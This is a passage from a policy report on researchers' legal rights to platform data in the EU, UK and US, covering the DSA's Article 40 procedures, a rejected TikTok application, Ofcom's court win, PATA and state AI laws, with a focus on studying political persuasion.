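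X's promises are vague about how much data it will provide, which is where earlier research APIs have been weakest. It will provide "appropriate volumes of data", but Bekavac and Palmieri note that nobody has defined what is appropriate. They want the auditor to compare the data from X's API with what users see. An auditor who checks only that X has an application form and a fee waiver could approve an API that omits half the posts.

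X has also appealed the fine. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reported at the end of July that the case was still pending and that a coalition of researchers had asked to take part. Samuel also describes a tracker of applications in which no applicant to X had received direct access, although researchers with a complaint may be more likely to contribute to it. The US government has announced that it will join X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If X wins, it could escape some of the obligations behind its promises.

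### AliExpress, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's other cases over researcher access have produced one settlement and no fines. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, offered commitments that included access to public data, and the Commission made them legally binding in June 2025. A company that settles this way avoids a finding that it broke the law.

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It objected to burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The companies can respond to such findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

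Both findings appear unresolved more than a year later. Meta agreed to binding commitments on 30 November 2026, but The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes changes to how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not to research tools. The Commission's action against TikTok that month concerned its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Meta has lowered its follower threshold to 100, so the pressure may have had some effect even without a final decision.

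### Whether researchers can scrape

To check a company's API, researchers need another source to compare it with. Bekavac and Mayer had to collect posts directly from the feeds, which they acknowledge conflicted with the platforms' terms. TikTok's research terms prohibit scraping, and Meta's prohibit automated collection outside the Content Library. Both companies also restrict combining their research data with other sources. Researchers who sign up for an API therefore agree not to use methods that would reveal its errors.

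According to the Commission's decision on X, Article 40(12) covers scraping, and a contract that forbids eligible researchers to scrape contradicts the law. Researchers don't need to ask permission, because waiting for an answer could itself cause undue delay. If the platform detects and blocks them, they can show that they meet the conditions and ask to continue. They still have to protect any personal data they collect.

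This legal position is strong, but relying on it is risky for researchers. The decision is addressed to X alone, and X has appealed. X has promised only to state that its terms do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could keep that promise and still block scrapers by technical means. TikTok or Meta could also argue that a particular researcher doesn't qualify, and a small non-profit might not be able to afford the dispute.

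The meaning of "publicly accessible" is also unsettled, because the DSA does not define it. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that it should include everything a platform recommends to users, along with the data sent to their devices. Under Meta's follower thresholds, a post could appear in the feeds of thousands of strangers and still not count as public for researchers.

### What circulated and who saw it

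Even complete public data would leave most questions about persuasion unanswered. In the Hungarian project, DRI could use X's data to find accounts that posted the same messages and add up the views those messages received. A list of the accounts' followers would not show who had seen the messages, because some followers may not have opened the app that day, and recommendation feeds show posts to many people who don't follow the account.

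Researchers can use an artificial account to record everything in its feed, but that feed may differ greatly from a real voter's, and the account can't be used to measure whether a message changes anyone's opinion. The platform's exposure logs would show which voters saw a message, but researchers have to request them under a separate DSA right, which has a much longer application process.

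## The European route to non-public data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) of the DSA gives researchers a right to records that only the company holds. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether researchers qualify and then requires the company to provide the data. This could be the most valuable right in the DSA for research on persuasion, because it covers exposure logs, which record what individual users saw, and the results of a company's own experiments. The procedure opened at the end of October 2025, but no application had succeeded by mid-September 2026.

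The detailed rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), or delegated act for short.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Vetted researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures companies take to reduce them. Article 34 of the DSA sorts these risks into four groups:

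- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The risk must come from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it.

For elections, the law covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects". Because foreseeable effects count, researchers can get data without first proving that a campaign changed votes. But the effects must be negative, and most persuasion is legitimate, so an applicant who wants to measure how well a party's videos win over voters has to explain what the harm would be, such as hidden payments to the people who made them. The company's annual risk assessment can help, because a company that has listed election manipulation as a risk can hardly object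 that the subject is irrelevant.

### Preparing a request

Suppose a team at an Austrian university suspects that a political party secretly paid TikTok influencers. The team wants to know whether undecided voters saw the influencers' videos and then changed their minds. It has surveyed a group of voters several times, and the voters have agreed to let TikTok match their usernames to its records.

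The team starts with TikTok's data catalogue. Every very large service must publish one that describes its datasets and suggests how researchers could access them. The team also has to consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The team can still request data that is available elsewhere if it shows that the other source is unreliable or unsuitable. Gaps researchers have found in TikTok's Research API could therefore support a request for the same posts through a regulator.

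The team then registers on the Commission's DSA data access portal. Each application covers one service, so comparing TikTok with Instagram would require two. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) lists seven conditions. Five match the conditions for public data: commercial independence, disclosure of funding, data security, necessity and proportionality, and a link to systemic risks. But applicants have to prove more for non-public data. They must state how much each funder gives and which grants are undecided, and disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough.

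The other two conditions apply only to non-public data. Every researcher must belong to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research to support a public-interest mission. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

To show that its request is necessary and proportionate, the team has to think about every field it wants. Its request might look like this:

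| Field | Why the team needs it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Video shown | To identify exposure to the paid influencers | Name only videos from a fixed list of accounts, and give a total for the rest |
| Time shown | To place the exposure before or after each survey | Round to the hour |
| Seconds watched | To distinguish watching from scrolling past | Use broad bands |
| Source of the video | To separate TikTok's recommendations from accounts the person follows | Use a single code |
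| User code | To connect exposure with survey answers | Create a new code for this project only |

The team should leave out private messages, contacts and precise locations, because its question doesn't depend on them.

It also needs a security plan. Viewing histories combined with voting intentions reveal political opinions, so the team would almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment. According to the Center for User Rights, this assessment must describe what the researchers will do with the data, why they need to, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and how the researchers will prevent it. The team can suggest how TikTok should deliver the data, but the regulator decides and may require a secure environment.

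### The regulators' decision and the platform's objections

The team can apply to Austria's coordinator or directly to Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision either way, and the Austrian assessment is only advice. The Irish regulator encourages researchers to apply in their own country first, partly because a local regulator can more easily check whether an organisation qualifies. When the DSA covered 25 services, Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of them.

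If Coimisiún na Meán approves the application, it sends TikTok a reasoned request that specifies the data, the method of access, and when access begins and ends. TikTok can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if providing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

Neither ground allows an automatic refusal. If TikTok claims the data doesn't exist, the regulator can examine the explanation. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns may justify tighter conditions of access, such as a confidentiality agreement.

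If TikTok disagrees with the regulator's ruling, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. TikTok can also go to court at any stage. A platform that thinks a researcher has no right to any data may need to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

| Step | Time limit |
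|---|---|
| The regulator approves or rejects the application | 80 working days, or longer if it explains why and sets a new date |
| The platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| The regulator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days at most |
| The platform provides access | By the date in the reasoned request |

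If everyone used all the time allowed and TikTok withheld the data until mediation ended, the process would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. Public holidays, an extension or a court case would add to that. A team that wanted the data by an election in early November would have to apply by mid-March. The procedure is better suited to investigating an election afterwards than to monitoring one in progress.

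TikTok must supply any codebooks and records of changes that the team needs to understand the data. It can't require researchers to delete or refresh their data, or prevent them from using standard software, unless the reasoned request provides for this. That is an improvement on the contract for its Research API. However, the team must apply again to reuse the data for another project or add a colleague.

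### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

The Irish regulator had expected far more interest than it got. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, before the procedure opened. Of these, 89% expected to apply, and 42% chose civic discourse, elections and public security as their main subject, followed by fundamental rights at 19%. The 103 researchers who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 602 applications, almost six each, partly because every platform requires a separate application. They expected to submit 448 of these in the first six months.

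By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. Their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

Forty-nine applications is about a ninth of what those 103 people alone had expected to submit in six months. The survey spread through research networks, so it probably reached unusually keen researchers, and saying they would apply didn't commit them to doing so. But the respondents also foresaw obstacles. Some 58% named funding as a barrier, 47% named the application process, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 39%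 had access to a secure environment.

None of the 49 applications had led to access by 20 May, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In June, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. On 16 September, Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still approved no applications. Bruns, who summarised the talk, adds that regulators examine applications closely and go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

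Some national regulators were still finding out who might apply. Hunsky (2026) reported in *AKOS* in October that Slovenia's regulator would hold an event on 2 December to build a network of interested researchers and that it planned to publish national guidance in 2027.

### The rejected TikTok application

*If at first you don't succeed* gives the most detailed account of an application, a failed request by Goanta and Iamnitchi. Their team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. Two of the three had taken part in a European Research Council pilot that discussed how the procedure should work, so they were better prepared than most applicants.

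The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok had apparently helped some candidates unfairly, and the Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok over election risks. The researchers asked for public posts they couldn't reliably get through TikTok's API. They also asked for non-public records, including shares outside the app, content users had reported, and internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

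They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed five of the seven conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Research organisation | Failed. The supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed. The team hadn't explained this in enough detail |
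| Disclosure of funding | Not among the failures |
| Security and confidentiality | Failed. The team hadn't sufficiently proved that it met the requirements |
| Necessity and proportionality | Failed. The team hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time frames |
| Systemic risk | Not among the failures |
| Publication of results | Failed. The team hadn't made clear what it would publish, given data protection concerns |

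Coimisiún na Meán evidently accepted that an election, covert payments and a recommendation system qualified as a systemic risk, which is encouraging for other researchers who study persuasion. However, all three applicants failed to establish that they belonged to a research organisation, despite having full-time university jobs, because the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish.

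Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had misunderstood the procedure. They had prepared their security and data management plans to the standard that had won them research grants. Grant applications are mostly a conversation between academics, but researchers applying under Article 40 are asking a public authority for a legal decision that is open to challenge in court. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that the whole decision came under Irish law.

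They now describe the process as "an institutional application with a researcher's face". A team should involve its university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, but few researchers know all of them. Universities that apply together may also need a contract that sets out who is liable if data leaks.

Goanta and Iamnitchi think they applied too soon. On 20 February, the day after the rejection, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish guidance for applicants. The two researchers advise others not to submit unfinished applications, which waste the applicants' time and take up space in a long queue. That is sensible advice for a single team, but regulators also need early applicants, because they can't develop consistent standards without cases to decide.

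### Asking for data that no outsider has seen

The main difficulty is that researchers have to specify data they have never seen, and better paperwork would not solve this. The Austrian team assumed that TikTok stores how many seconds a person watched, but it may record only whether someone watched to the end. TikTok can object if the team requests a field that doesn't exist, but a request for everything TikTok records about each view may fail the test of necessity. The rules also include no procedure for revising a request after the company has received it. If the team later discovers a better field, it may have to apply again and wait up to another 80 working days.

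The data catalogues should make this easier. They must describe the structure of each dataset, and companies must update them to reflect newly identified risks. But the companies write the catalogues and don't have to list everything. According to Bruns, Weller described the catalogues published so far as underdeveloped and "highly superficial". Researchers can legally request data that a catalogue omits, but first they have to know or guess that it exists. The academics in the 2020 election project had this problem even though they worked directly with Meta's staff.

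Researchers can look elsewhere for clues about what data platforms hold. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute has mapped the kinds of data that platforms keep internally, and the German research institute GESIS was preparing a website to monitor the catalogues. The data that platforms send to users' browsers also helps. For example, a researcher could cite the field names that Bekavac and Mayer found in TikTok's browser data as evidence that TikTok holds the corresponding information.

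Later applicants should have an easier time, because regulators must publish a summary of every reasoned request on the portal, including a description of the data and the method of access. Other teams will be able to use these summaries to request the same fields from the same company, but the summaries can't help anyone until a regulator approves the first application.

### Whether "data" includes documents and company experiments

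Researchers and companies also disagree about what the right covers. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Platforms tend to interpret it as anonymised totals in datasets they have already designed. A company that interpreted it this way might offer the Austrian team a monthly table of views by age group. Like Facebook's link data, the table would show which groups saw the influencers' videos, but the team couldn't connect it with any voter's survey answers. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences may also want material that isn't numerical, such as the instructions a company gives its moderators.

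The delegated act supports a broader interpretation. Its examples of data that researchers can request include:

- the content that individual users saw and how they responded;
- data used to personalise recommendations;
- data on the targeting of advertisements;
- archives of moderated content and records of changes to moderation systems;
- results of A/B tests, the industry's term for experiments on random groups of users.

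The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, also counts internal documentation among the data researchers can request. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, tells applicants that they may request any type of data if they meet the conditions. Companies can reply that the law's examples of data appear in its recitals, which explain its purpose but don't create rights on their own. Regulators will probably have to settle which data researchers can request when the first cases are contested.

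Researchers can therefore request data from companies' experiments. The delegated act refers to tests of new features before their release, but it presents its list only as examples, so a company would have a weak case for excluding experiments on existing features. A company could more plausibly object on the basis of trade secrets, since test results can reveal what it plans to build. A secure environment or a confidentiality agreement would address much of that concern.

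Company experiments provide limited evidence of persuasion. The law covers data that a company already holds, so researchers can't require it to run a new test. Companies also usually measure clicks and time spent, not opinions. If TikTok had once shown fewer political videos to a random 1% of its users, its records would reveal how much political content each group saw and whether people used the app less, but not whether anyone voted differently. To estimate the effect on voting, researchers would need to combine the change in exposure with an estimate of the videos' effect from another study.

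Records of changes to ranking systems could be just as useful. A vetted researcher could request a dated list of the changes made during the period of a study. Readers of the 2020 election studies did not have such a list.

### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews

One early application concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above the links in its search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes a request it sent to the German coordinator in the week the procedure opened. It wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google and read the Overview. It argued that Overviews could deprive news sites of readers and income, which would threaten media pluralism.

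AlgorithmWatch had made one earlier request, on 17 February 2024, the day the right was originally due to take effect. It asked for data about the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules took another 20 months, by which time the elections had passed.

AlgorithmWatch's tests show why outsiders would want internal records. Google said it wouldn't show AI Overviews for news or political topics. But when AlgorithmWatch searched for information about the German government in September 2025, several Overviews stated that Olaf Scholz was still chancellor, months after he had left office. AlgorithmWatch and other organisations then complained to the German regulator. In later tests, Overviews appeared less often on political subjects, but the organisations couldn't tell whether Google had responded to the complaint or changed the system for another reason.

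The requested figures would show how much people rely on Google's summaries, but not the content of those summaries or whether people believed it. Even the effect on website visits would be difficult to estimate. Suppose people click a link after 60% of searches without an Overview and 35% of searches with one. Google may show Overviews mainly for simple questions that need no further reading, so some of that 25-point gap might exist without them. An experiment in which Google randomly withheld Overviews from some users would show how much of the gap they cause. To study persuasion, researchers would also need the text of the Overviews people saw, along with the searches that produced them.

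Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision because Google's EU base is in Ireland. If Weller's account is right, no regulator had approved this request or any other by mid-September 2026.

### Privacy law and the September 2026 guidelines

Article 40(4) greatly weakens the privacy-law argument Facebook used to explain its delay in releasing link data. According to the delegated act, the article creates a legal obligation to share the data specified in a reasoned request, and the GDPR allows companies to process personal data when this is necessary to meet such an obligation. The act also covers sensitive information such as political opinions.

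Researchers still need their own legal basis for processing personal data. They can usually rely on a task in the public interest or on a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to users. Sensitive data requires an additional justification. Regulators may consult data protection authorities about an application, which could catch serious problems early but also cause delays.

On 17 September 2026 the EU's privacy regulators adopted the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, DSA regulators and privacy authorities should consult each other when a case involves both laws, which should make researchers less likely to receive contradictory answers. The contents list has sections on recommendation systems, advertising, minors and risk assessment, but none specifically on researchers' access, so applicants will have to rely mainly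 on the delegated act.

The guidelines may also help researchers indirectly. The EDPB thinks a company that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which must describe how the company uses personal data. A researcher who obtained one would have a much better idea of which records to request.

### The case for strict vetting

Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict vetting even though they were rejected themselves. They argue that research on systemic risks deals with Europe's deepest vulnerabilities, and that citizens would be disappointed if regulators released such sensitive data without strong safeguards. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic sold the data, supports their argument because it shows that academics don't always handle data honestly. Careful decisions also protect successful applicants, because a platform that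 wants to resist a request will look for mistakes to challenge in court.

Platforms have urged caution, claiming that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently. Weller observed that the same companies regularly sell data. Negligence by researchers would still be harmful, but these sales suggest that the companies have motives besides privacy.

Strict vetting costs some researchers much more than others. A large university can provide lawyers, security specialists and a secure environment, while a small non-profit may have to pay for all three before it knows whether it will get any data. Regulators could reduce this burden by asking for less proof of security when the data is less sensitive. For example, the totals from an A/B test on a million people reveal far less about any one of them than a month of that person's political viewing history might. The delegated act already requires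 regulators to decide the conditions of access case by case, so they could do this without a change in the law.

The ban on sharing data is harder to defend in its present form. Vetted researchers can't show the data even to their peer reviewers. The error in Facebook's link data went unnoticed for a long time even though many teams had access. If only one team can see a dataset, a similar error could easily go unnoticed for even longer. Regulators could approve a second team to check important findings, but under the current rules that team would have to submit its own application and might wait another 80 working days for a decision.

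## Access rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

Outside the EU, researchers have even weaker rights to data. British law allows the government to create a right of access, but the government has not done so. In the United States, senators have introduced bills to create a similar right several times, but Congress has never passed one.

British and American researchers can sometimes use the EU's right to public data instead. Their project has to help explain a risk in the EU, so a study of only a British general election would not qualify.

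### The British power to create access

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added section 154A to the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content. The section allows but does not require a government minister to make regulations obliging online services to give information to independent researchers studying "online safety matters". DSIT, the British technology department, says the government took this power because platforms had no obligation to share such data.

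The Act leaves nearly all the detail to the regulations, including how researchers apply, who decides, what fees they pay and how they must protect the data. It counts research as independent unless it is carried out on behalf of a regulated service. That definition could include journalists and campaign groups, but the regulations may restrict access to particular kinds of researcher, service or research. Section 154A doesn't mention elections, whereas the DSA does, so whether a study of political persuasion qualifies will depend on how the government defines eligible research.

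The regulations can't require a company to break data protection law. But anyone deciding whether sharing data would break that law must take the new duty to share into account, which should make it harder for companies to refuse on privacy grounds. Enforcement could be tough, since the Act lets the regulations provide for inspections and fines and create new criminal offences.

Before making regulations, the government must consult Ofcom (the online safety regulator), the Information Commissioner, companies and researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set. The power to make them has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but the government had not published a consultation by 30 March 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). No regulations exist yet, so a British researcher who is refused access by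 a platform cannot appeal under this law.

### Ofcom's three options

Ofcom had already examined how access might work. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, published in July 2025, gave the government three options:

1. Clarify the existing rules, so that researchers and companies know what the law already allows.
2. Require companies to accredit researchers by a standard procedure, supply the data and handle appeals. A regulator would step in if they failed to do so.
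3. Create an independent intermediary to accredit researchers and give them secure access.

The first option is the quickest, but it wouldn't produce any data that a company wants to withhold. The second resembles the EU's right to public data and has the same weakness, because the company decides who gets access. X's handling of applications shows how serious that weakness can be.

Ofcom described three kinds of intermediary. A direct access intermediary would run the interface researchers use to access data that stays with the company. A notice to service intermediary would approve a project and tell the company which data to provide, much as national regulators do under Article 40(4) of the DSA. A repository intermediary would itself host the data.

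A repository has a large advantage for persuasion research because it could store exposure data during an election, before posts disappear and before anyone knows which campaign will matter. But it would also be a valuable target for hackers, and someone would have to decide in advance what to store. The notice model avoids a central store, but researchers would again have to request records they have never seen.

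### The Taskforce's proposals

Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce to work out what Britain should do about data access. In June, Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026) complained in the taskforce's interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, that the government still had no plan to carry out Ofcom's recommendations. Katharine Dommett, who studies digital politics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the report that researchers could not answer basic questions about who was active in election campaigns or whether campaign material was a deepfake.

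The final report followed on 9 September. It concluded that no single route would meet every research need and recommended three, according to Gardener (2026), in *Final report*:

- Scraping, with clearer legal guidance for researchers who collect public data.
- Data donation, with standard procedures for people who want to share their own data.
- A statutory intermediary, which would accredit researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms hold.

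It also wanted platforms to keep providing research APIs, particularly for work that needs data in real time.

Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* how these options would develop at different speeds. Guidance on scraping could come soon, and Parliament could later give researchers formal legal protection. Data donation might move from occasional downloads to a continuous feed of a volunteer's data. The intermediary would take longest, because the government would first have to settle its funding, governance and technical design.

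This order makes sense administratively, but it leaves the most important evidence on persuasion until last. Scraping would help Dommett find out who is campaigning and whether a video is fake, but not which voters saw it. Donated data would show this for volunteers, who may differ from everyone else. Only the intermediary could provide exposure logs for people who did not volunteer, or the results of a company's own experiments.

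Technology companies want a narrower system. Project DisCo's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, published by a technology trade association, warns that researchers could identify people by combining a company's data with other datasets, and that hostile states might pose as academics. It recommends starting with fixed sets of aggregated data. It also recommends letting companies reject irrelevant requests and check how researchers use the data, partly because outsiders may misunderstand internal records.

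Misunderstanding is a real danger, but good documentation would reduce it without letting a company supervise its critics. Aggregated data would be safer for users, but it would have the same limits as Facebook's link data. The trade association's concern about cost is more justified for small services, since the Online Safety Act covers far more companies than the DSA's strictest rules do.

### The High Court ruling for Ofcom

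Researchers in Britain can't yet demand data, but section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety work. In February 2026, Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for user numbers, content moderation figures and the number of users who had seen harmful content.

Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's data demands in court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X complained no regulator had ever sent it a more onerous demand, and that Meta objected to detailed questions about seven of its services. Ofcom answered that it needed the data to find out whether the new law was working and that it had already narrowed its request.

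The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October 2026. The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) analyses two of the companies' arguments. One was that Ofcom had used its general power to bypass a separate system of transparency reports, which covers less information and could not have started before June. The court replied that the two powers had different purposes. Transparency reports are meant for the public, while Ofcom wanted this information for its own use and might not be legally allowed to publish it.

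The companies also accused Ofcom of deciding in advance to build an in-house database and then looking for a legal justification. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time, but found that it had consulted properly and kept an open mind. The court also rejected the claim that the requests were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

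The ruling strengthens Ofcom but gives researchers nothing directly. Suppose a company tells Ofcom that 3 million British users saw posts from an illegal foreign influence campaign. Ofcom could use that figure to decide whether to investigate. A researcher could not require the company to disclose the figure or identify which users saw the posts. Without knowing who saw them, the researcher could not learn whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. Ofcom also chooses its questions to enforce the law, so it may never ask about lawful persuasion.

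The British rules also leave out some AI chatbots. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content, but not one that only writes its own replies in private. The government plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to more chatbots, but this would not by itself give researchers access to conversations.

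### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) is the best-known American proposal. Senators from both parties introduced versions in 2022 and 2023, and Boutopoulou reported in September 2026 that it was before the Senate again. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, lists two other bills with similar aims, the Social Media DATA Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, neither of which became law.

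Under the 2023 version of PATA, a researcher at an American university or non-profit would submit a project to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much academic science. If the NSF approved it, the platform would have to provide the data under privacy and security safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission could take action against a platform that refused. Large platforms would also have to publish some information continuously, including a library of advertisements, data on widely seen posts and descriptions of their ranking systems.

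The bill would also protect researchers from lawsuits over automated data collection if they followed certain privacy rules. This might be as useful as the access itself, because researchers could check a company's data against posts they had collected themselves. Collecting those posts is now legally risky. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping public web pages probably does not violate the main US law against computer hacking, but a company can still sue a scraper for breaking its terms of use. X brought such a claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A district judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was meant to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A lawsuit like this might force a small research team to shut down even if the team won.

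### Constitutional objections to forced disclosure

PATA would almost certainly be challenged in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and companies have cited the limit on compelled speech in challenges to several transparency laws.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose ordinary commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's services, provided the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A law requiring platforms to disclose their records is therefore more likely to be upheld if courts treat those records as facts of this kind.

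A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often they acted against such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce the requirements. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), another appeals court blocked a Maryland law that made news websites publish details of political advertisements and keep records for state inspectors.

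Other rulings have favoured disclosure. In 2022, appeals courts upheld some general reporting duties in Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, though the court in the Florida case objected to a duty to explain every removal. The Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent the cases back. Its majority treated a platform's selection of posts for a feed as expression, which strengthens companies' argument that intrusive questions about how they rank posts burden their speech.

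PATA's requests for exposure data should be easier to defend than California's reports. A log entry that a user saw a video at nine o'clock is a fact, and giving it confidentially to a researcher doesn't require the company to take a position. A request for every post that a company considers extremist would be closer to the California law. Researchers could lower the legal risk by naming the posts or accounts they want to study instead of asking the company to identify harmful ones.

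Companies could also challenge a researcher access law as an unlawful search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for guest records before they face a penalty, so an access law would probably need to give companies a similar chance. Companies could also argue that forcing them to disclose trade secrets takes their property without compensation. Confidentiality rules would weaken that argument, but might also prevent other researchers from checking the results.

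### What state AI laws make companies report

States have moved faster than Congress on AI, but their laws mostly concern dangers other than persuasion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and inform the state of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

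California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified means such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. This definition would not cover a chatbot that covertly shifted a million votes. Outside researchers can read what developers publish, but incident reports go to the state, which releases only an anonymised summary.

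California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, comes somewhat closer to addressing persuasion harm. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data without personal details. The totals will be hard to interpret because a company that reports 10,000 referrals may have a dangerous chatbot, an unusually good system for detecting distress, or a large number of users.

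Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, mostly to prevent emotional dependence, self-harm and delusions. Several focused on children because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. JCOTS still found a lack of independent, verifiable testing and urged Virginia to require more transparency. The California and New York laws do not fill that gap because none lets an outside researcher request conversation logs or the results of a company's experiments.

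### Pressure on researchers who study platforms

In 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from academics who had studied election rumours, including researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. The Republicans believed these researchers had helped the government censor conservatives by reporting posts to platforms. The researchers answered that reporting a post was itself free speech and that the platforms had made their own decisions. Stanford's group stopped its work on election rumours in 2024, after costly investigations and lawsuits.

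The Trump administration makes a similar complaint about the DSA. Its officials argue that platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure to reduce "systemic risks" can lead them to remove lawful posts by Americans. They also object that American companies will pay most of the fines. The European Commission replies that the DSA doesn't decide which opinions are legal and that it applies to every large service in the EU, including Chinese ones.

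In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considers responsible for censoring Americans. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms punish opinions they disliked. HateAid called the ban an act of repression.

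Another of the five, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives permanently in the United States. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

Research and campaigning can overlap, as the administration argues. Ahmed's group has openly pressed platforms to remove accounts, and regulators can use researchers' findings as evidence for a fine. But access to data doesn't give researchers the right to take posts down, and someone who suspects a platform of suppressing conservatives needs the same exposure logs as someone who suspects it of spreading falsehoods. Visa bans especially threaten foreign academics at American universities, who could lose their jobs and homes as well as a research project.

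This pressure is also a problem for PATA, which would put the NSF in charge of approving projects. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would no longer support anti-misinformation research that could be used to restrict Americans' speech, and it cancelled many grants. A government that dislikes a line of research could therefore block it without changing the law. Britain faces a milder version of this risk if ministers keep close control over its intermediary. In the EU, national regulators decide on applications and must be independent of their governments.

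### The three systems compared

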